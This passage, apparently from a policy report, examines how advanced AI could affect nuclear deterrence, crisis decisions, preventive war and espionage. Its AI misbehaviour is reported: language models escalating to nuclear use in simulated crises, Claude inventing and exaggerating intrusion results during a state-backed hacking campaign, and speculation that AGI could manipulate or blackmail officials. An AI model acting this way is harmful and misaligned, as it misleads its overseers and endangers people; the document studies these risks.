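Britain promises to keep at least one submarine on patrol, so it can be close to the first column, and better detection would threaten its deterrent before a larger power's. Adding other kinds of weapon helps the defender greatly. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying all of them is 90 per cent against ten submarines, but 33 per cent against ten submarines and a hundred mobile launchers.

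The multiplication is valid only if the submarines' fates are independent, and a breakthrough in AI could link them. Suppose an attacker has a new detection method with a 90 per cent chance of exposing every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of exposing none. Each submarine still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of losing all ten is now 90 per cent instead of 35. Stolen patrol plans or a hidden flaw in the fleet's software would have the same effect. States therefore gain more from having several kinds of weapon, with different weaknesses, than from having more of one kind. The attacker also faces a risk, since there is a 10 per cent chance that the method fails and all ten submarines fire back.

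Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. Suppose engineers tell a president that an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten enemy submarines. The president thinks they are as likely to be wrong as right, and that if they are wrong, the true figure is 90 per cent. The chance of destroying all ten is then about 63 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the engineers are right. Tests could settle the doubt, but the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

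Navies can partly test their ability to detect foreign submarines by following them in peacetime, but they cannot rehearse destroying a whole nuclear force at once while the enemy reacts. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an unrehearsed operation that depends on thousands of uncertain steps.

A cautious government might therefore hold back even if its plan of attack would work. A government might also be overconfident, perhaps because a persuasive AI advised it, and launch an attack that fails. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, whatever the technology can do. A state that merely fears losing its deterrent might even go to war first ("Preventive war and sabotage against a rival's AI programme").

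### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A missile defence has an easier task after a first strike because it faces only the weapons that survived. Suppose one submarine survives and launches 40 warheads, and the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average two get through, and the chance of stopping all 40 is only 13 per cent. If the chance of stopping each warhead rises to 99 per cent, the chance of stopping them all is 67 per cent. A shared weakness could make these estimates wrong, such as a kind of decoy that fools every interceptor.

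Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, because the opponent can design its weapons to evade it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Fractional orbital systems carry warheads part of the way around the earth in orbit, so they can arrive from an unexpected direction. Decoys are cheaper than warheads, and each one adds to the defence's work. A state could also deliver some of its weapons without missiles. Russia's concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also thinks that a state facing a perfect shield would be tempted to smuggle weapons into the other country in advance.

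These responses would preserve deterrence but create new dangers, because a government would find it harder to guard, recall or account for weapons hidden abroad or on the seabed. A modest form of this contest has already begun. In January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would greatly strengthen its air and missile defences under the name Golden Dome, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

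### Interfering with command systems

Submarines are of little use for retaliation if their crews never receive an order to fire. Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces, and a very capable AI might disable them or take them over. The best-known defence is an air gap, the absence of any connection to outside networks. Nuclear command systems are already air-gapped to a significant degree, and Fearon argues that states could make the gaps much more thorough. For orders that still have to travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

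The effects of a successful cyberattack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the connection. Sabotage of the weapons might last longer, but the attacker would be relying on hidden software to work the first time, against systems it could not openly test.

Air gaps do not stop an AI from manipulating the people who work behind them. Fearon considers whether AGI could brainwash or blackmail officers, or even a country's leaders, and admits that he does not know what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world. An AI with that much influence would not need a disarming strike, because it could persuade a government never to retaliate.

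The more a state fears losing its communications, the more reason it has to let its forces fire without a last-minute order. Engineers can program missiles before launch to need no further contact, which prevents an enemy from hijacking them. But nobody can then recall the missiles, and Fearon himself calls this dangerous.

### Means that nobody foresees

All these countermeasures address threats that people have already imagined, but a superintelligence might find a new one. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon", an AI that could overcome cyber defences, disable command systems and outwit any opposing force. It cites a comparison between the owner of such an AI and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs.

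Past surprises give this reply some force. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A list of good countermeasures therefore cannot prove that nuclear deterrence is safe from superintelligence. Even a small chance of an unforeseen way to defeat it is worth preparing for if the consequences would be terrible enough.

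But the reply cannot show whether such a method exists, how likely it is, or whether a superintelligence would find it before rivals did. Fearon objects that if people can credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, they can always invent another threat, and no policy can answer them all. The only sensible course would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

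He proposes that no intelligence could travel faster than light, predict a private coin toss without the necessary information, or foresee exactly how a complicated war would unfold. He acknowledges that these limits are loose. They count more against a guaranteed disarming strike than against one that would probably succeed.

A government would also have to be convinced that an unforeseen weapon would work. Perhaps only the AI would understand why the plan should succeed, and a full test would be impossible. The government would be risking its cities on the advice of a system whose goals it might not fully know. It might still accept the advice if the AI had been right about many other surprising things. Fearon's case is therefore strongest while AI is improving on known ways of finding and attacking weapons, and weakest if one state has a superintelligence that it has good reason to trust.

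### Decisions in a crisis

Nuclear war could also begin without anyone planning a disarming strike. Fearon thinks a deliberate strike out of the blue is unlikely, even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Better AI for finding submarines would increase that fear on both sides, even if neither government was confident enough to strike first in calmer times.

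A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. In that time, officers must decide whether a warning is real and leaders must choose a response. AI could check the data faster, leaving people more time to think. But faster cyberattacks and automated conventional forces could use up the time saved.

In Foreign Affairs, Dumbacher warns that AI in warning systems could hallucinate, reporting things that are not there, or be spoofed, meaning that someone deceives it with false signals. She argues that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent both. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

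How much leaders should trust an alarm depends heavily on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If leaders in a crisis think the chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm should make them 91 per cent sure that missiles are coming. If they have overestimated their rival's hostility, they may launch because of a false alarm. AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would cause fewer scares, but an alarm in the same crisis would make leaders 99 per cent sure. An exaggerated fear of AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if the AI could not disarm anyone.

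Delegating the decision to a machine would remove Petrov's kind of doubt. A government might still do it if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders, or if it thought an automatic threat would be more believable. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. Less control would also make a mistake harder to stop.

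Rendall and colleagues allow that AI might decide more rationally than frightened or exhausted people. But they note that it learns partly from human data, so it may absorb human biases, and that clever opponents can manipulate it. They also cite Payne's earlier argument about the Cuban missile crisis. Officials on each side tried to understand what the other was feeling, and an AI programmed to assume a purely rational opponent might have made mistakes that they avoided.

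Most nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use ("How the United States and China have behaved so far"). Such a promise would not stop a president from relying on an AI's summary of what the enemy is doing. With only a few minutes to decide, the president might have no other source.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in such crises by having large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play national leaders or advisers. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study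 is now mainly of historical interest. In another early experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer game in 2026 with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

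To imitate the confusion of war, the rules sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. For nuclear-level actions, the chance of such an accident was between 5 and 15 per cent. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against targets such as troops. Each model played 14 sides in all, and it reached each level in the following share of them:

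| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be too high because they include every action at or above that level, and some of the higher actions were threats. In one game, Claude threatened a strategic strike and explained that this stayed "below actual nuclear use". The figures for all-out war also need care. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because accidents escalated its lesser choices. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several small strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

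Payne found that threats rarely made the other side back down. After nuclear-level actions, opponents reduced their own level of violence only 25 per cent of the time. No model surrendered or made even a minimal concession, although eight of the options allowed it. Deadlines also seemed to change behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly by holding back. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

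Later work used simpler questions and far more of them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers changed the country the model was advising and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

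*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which nine models advised a country that had the world's only nuclear weapons, so a strike would win without any risk of retaliation. The models read the same history of nine increasingly hostile rounds and made a single decision in the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

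### From games to governments

These experiments are weak evidence of what governments would do, partly because their rules may have made escalation a good strategy. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A side could therefore benefit from a strike that, in reality, would probably bring retaliation from the victim's submarines. The instructions for some games also stated that a model's opportunity might not come again.

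Models may also treat a game differently from a real request. In the language experiment, several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. Real leaders have families and cities to lose, advisers who argue with them, allies who object and officers who may refuse an order. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* concludes that the abstract King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. The RUSI researcher instead builds detailed scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players.

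The results are more relevant to AI as an adviser. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A model that seemed cautious in peacetime tests might give very different advice as a deadline approached. Perry World House expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly because they must fit it into their training, doctrine and routines. Slow adoption would give them time to find such problems if they test the models under pressure as well as in calm conditions.

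They would also need to ask each question more than once. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once during a crisis would see a single recommendation and the reasons for it, with no sign that the same model might give a different one if asked again.

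## Preventive war and sabotage against a rival's AI programme

A government that fears what a rival's AI could do to its own nuclear forces could start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. It could also sabotage the rival's AI programme and hope to avoid a war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he exaggerated, fear of decline has been a common reason for states to attack.

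### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is therefore a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a settlement.

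One reason is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own strength and how much it would sacrifice, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating both. The rival may then mistake a real warning for a bluff. With AI, a government could also have reason to understate its strength, because a rival that knew how advanced its programme was might attack. Demonstrating the system would prove what it can do, but might also show the rival how to copy or counter it.

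Another possible reason is that the prize is indivisible, like a holy site that two religions claim. Fearon found this less convincing because, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains, states usually have several issues to trade against one another and could even draw lots. Two states could in principle draw lots for sole control of a superintelligence too, though it may look like a prize that nobody can share. But the loser would have no reason to respect the result while it could still fight, and once it couldn't, it would have no protection from the winner.

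That difficulty is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit its future strength and a declining state that would like to accept. Both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it can.

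In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a way to make such a promise about AI more believable. The United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without this safeguard. He suspects the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself this much. China would also need some way to check that the safeguard was real.

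### A two-period example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would settle who gets it in both years. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, and war would cost it 0.1. Attacking is therefore worth

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

If the declining state waits, its rival's progress in AI will cut its chance of winning a war next year to 5 per cent. After subtracting war losses of 0.05, its expected payoff from fighting then would be 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so the rival would have no reason to leave it anything. The most the rival can give it now is this year's whole prize, worth 1. The declining state attacks because it expects more than that from fighting now.

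If the war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1, the rival can expect 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave 1.2 to the declining state and 0.8 to the rival. But the declining state would have to wait until next year for 0.2 of its share, when the rival could keep it.

The result depends on how far the declining state expects to fall and on what a war now would cost it:

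| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war now | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Attacks |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.45 | Waits |
| 5% | 1, because of nuclear retaliation | 0.2 | 1 | Waits |

With a war cost of 0.1, the declining state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning next year to be below 15 per cent. The last row assumes that the rival's nuclear forces would survive the attack (see "Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI").

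Whether a state attacks depends on how fast its chance of winning falls, as well as how far. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war costs 0.05 for every year that remains. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning can expect 5.5 from attacking at once. If waiting a year would cut its chance to 24 per cent, it can get no more than 2.71 by waiting, so it attacks. If its chance instead falls by four percentage points a year and reaches 24 per cent only in the tenth year, waiting is worth up to 5.59. The state then stays at peace because the rival can compensate it for each small loss as it happens.

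In *War as a commitment problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to such large, fast shifts in power. They include preventive wars, attacks by states that gain a big advantage from striking first, and conflicts over things that would make their owner stronger in later disputes. Taiwan could become the object of this last kind of conflict, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

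An intelligence explosion would, almost by definition, be a large and fast shift in power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing towards superintelligence therefore risks a major war unless its rivals fail to understand what it is building, fail to detect the project, or think they can win the race themselves. They doubt that a project of the necessary size could stay secret. A rival might hope to limit its attack to computer networks or a few data centres and consider that safer than letting the project finish.

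### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this threat of attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each state would know that its rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give it dominance through AI, so no state would start one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

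*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to act against a rival's bid for AI dominance because the bid threatens them whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help.

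The saboteur could choose from an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe:

1. Spy on the project to learn what to attack.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data.
3. Launch open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. Strike data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

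Starting low gives the other government time to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough.

For mutual threats of sabotage to be stable, governments would need to know how their rivals planned to escalate, so that they did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would also need to tell a dangerous project from a commercial chatbot, perhaps through inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also advise states not to protect the data centres so well that sabotage becomes impossible.

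The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What states try to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When they carry out the threat | After the attack | Before the project is finished |
| What the other side loses | Its cities | At first, its AI project |

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) lists seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. Two of them are certainty about who attacked and the ability to retaliate after a first strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM needs neither, because the saboteur acts first and the threat of sabotage can deter a project even if no one knows who would carry it out. This answers those two objections, but a state that acts first depends even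 more on recognising a dangerous project in time and being able to stop it.

### Red lines and visibility

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI research may be automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis objects that a red line at fully automated research might leave rivals almost no time to act. If they drew the line earlier, they would have trouble telling dangerous systems from useful ones, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

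Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections give an automated research programme months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. The comparison with cyberattacks is limited, because a gradual shift from human to AI researchers inside a company is harder to notice than a blackout.

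Rivals would also have to see that change from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids, and an intelligence agency spots 90 per cent of those but also mistakes 10 per cent of the harmless projects for bids. It would raise the alarm over 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects on average. If each alarm led to an attack, about two out of three attacks would hit a harmless project. The United States made a similar mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

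Inspections would reduce both errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument is less circular if spies can supply the first evidence ("What advanced AI does to espionage and secrecy"). Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on spies at first and agree on inspections later, but until then states would be using the evidence most likely to mislead them.

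### Hardened data centres and short delays

A state that expected sabotage could protect its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney suggest putting them underground or spreading the training of a model over many sites. The state could also rebuild whatever it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off so much heat that burying them would be hard, and that the companies running them have lax security. Protection would take money and time that a racing state would rather spend on AI, so the threat of sabotage might slow a project even if nobody carried it out.

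Spreading the work over many sites may be a bigger problem for the saboteur. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran, probably reached only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected, according to MIRI. AI chips in different buildings, with different owners and designs, would be harder to disable all at once. If a saboteur damaged a model during training, its developers could go back to an earlier copy. Abecassis has also seen the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects in several simulation games. In the games he had seen, their progress slowed but never stopped. These games are weak evidence because the players were guessing at future technology, but they show that sabotage need not end a race.

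How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. If that gap still held, sabotage that set the United States back six months would erase its lead. It could also put China in front, giving the United States the same reason to sabotage China. Delaney expects China to combine any sabotage with an offer to limit its own AI, since continuing to race after an attack would probably provoke escalation.

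Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would work. A state that gives in loses its AI programme now instead of later, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it nine times in ten. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, compared with 0 for giving up. If successful sabotage also came with a further punishment worth 10, trying would be worth 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and the state would stop. But punishing the state beyond its AI project means more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder.

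Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would not have to give up AI. If rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, such as automated research, the state could use slower ones and keep many of the benefits. In the example, the state would choose the slower methods if they were worth more than 5. The reply therefore works only if a state thinks it can be safe and prosperous without superintelligence.

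Another approach is to make sabotage less effective. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A rival has less reason to attack data centres that would survive. But if they are close to producing a superintelligence, protecting them also removes the rival's milder options and could push it towards a larger attack. Resilience is therefore safest when the rival has some other assurance about what is going on inside the data centres.

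### Escalation between nuclear powers

Sabotage is tempting partly because a state loses less by it than by going to war. In the two-period example, the declining state gains 0.45 if sabotage keeps its chance of winning next year at 50 per cent instead of 5. If it loses 0.1 by attempting sabotage, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 22 per cent. If the attempt also carried a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war in which the state would lose 1, the threshold would rise to 44 per cent. If the state would lose 10 in that war, sabotage would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.

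The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think this threat could deter China from sabotaging American AI, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier. A government might decide to accept the risk of domination by a rival rather than start a war that could destroy it within days. An attack would also break with present norms, under which training an AI is normal business and bombing a data centre is an act of war.

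Hendrycks and Khoja think that norms will change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from racing to superintelligence, and that MAIM's agreed steps would reduce it. Without such steps, a government might go straight to war. They suggest Russia could do this if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models.

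Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may also dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be more willing to take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. On this view, the danger of war is low for years, then rises quickly when leaders have the least time to negotiate.

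Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's rough judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39 per cent.

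### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s, American officials considered ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes and sabotage. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting together. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but China's used uranium, so the officials had known less about the programme than they thought.

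The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in 1964 fits the two-period example. Some American analysts had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack might only delay it. China took more than a decade to build missiles that could reach the continental United States. A superintelligence could give its owner a much larger advantage in much less time, so the decision is only weak evidence that a government would show the same restraint over AI.

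On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War, and defenders of the raid give it much of the credit. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb. After the raid, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

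Iran's nuclear programme has been a target for longer. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged machines at the Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz and other sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attacker that only delays a programme has to be ready to attack again, and Hendrycks and Khoja, writing that September, compared MAIM to the "ongoing" American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear development.

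| Case | Effect on the programme | Effect on motive and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | None, because the United States held back | China tested a bomb within weeks |
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraq lost the reactor | Iraq began a larger secret programme |
| Iran, 2025 | Estimates ranged from months to two years | Inspectors lost access to key material |

In March 2025, three months before the strikes, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The attackers were unwilling to let it keep the ability to build one quickly. A government that treated AI the same way might attack a rival over what its data centres could do, whatever the rival was using them for.

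Unlike Iraq and Iran, the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on an AI programme may also do less lasting damage than an attack on a reactor, because engineers can copy a trained model to another building in hours. Chips are harder to replace, so destroying enough of them could delay the programme until factories had made more. This gives both sides a further reason to worry about who controls Taiwan.

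## What advanced AI does to espionage and secrecy

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI programme, or sign a treaty limiting it, first has to find out what the rival is doing, which is the job of its intelligence services. The argument that separate armies cannot last also applies to these services, although they can help prevent wars as well as start them.

### Cheaper break-ins and faster reading

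In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the break-ins to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

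The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, but Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes.

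If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many break-ins. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. Others have since tried similar methods. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by August 2026 suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The firm is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject.

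Claude also sorted the data it stole. Inside one technology company, it searched databases, picked out proprietary information and graded it by intelligence value. This sorting could matter as much as the break-ins, because agencies have long collected more than their staff can read. On 10 September 2001 the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, picked up a message in Arabic saying that the next day was "zero hour", but did not translate it until 12 September. The message named no target, so a faster translation might not have prevented the attacks, but AI can now translate such a message in seconds.

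AI might also let agencies read encrypted messages that they can now only intercept. The NSA has called discoveries by AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

AI may make it much harder for intelligence officers to stay hidden when they travel under false names, because it makes it easier to match stolen government records with flight lists, hotel bookings and street-camera footage. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and the CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution.

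### What British tests have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of an expert's time.

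In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not measure precisely how much better, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

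AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. The two ranges it used in the spring had no defenders, and the models started with a foothold inside. Zero Energy, a range it finished later, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
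|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the model's goal is to take control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models did original security research to get in, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges.

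The test was easier than attacking a real target. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

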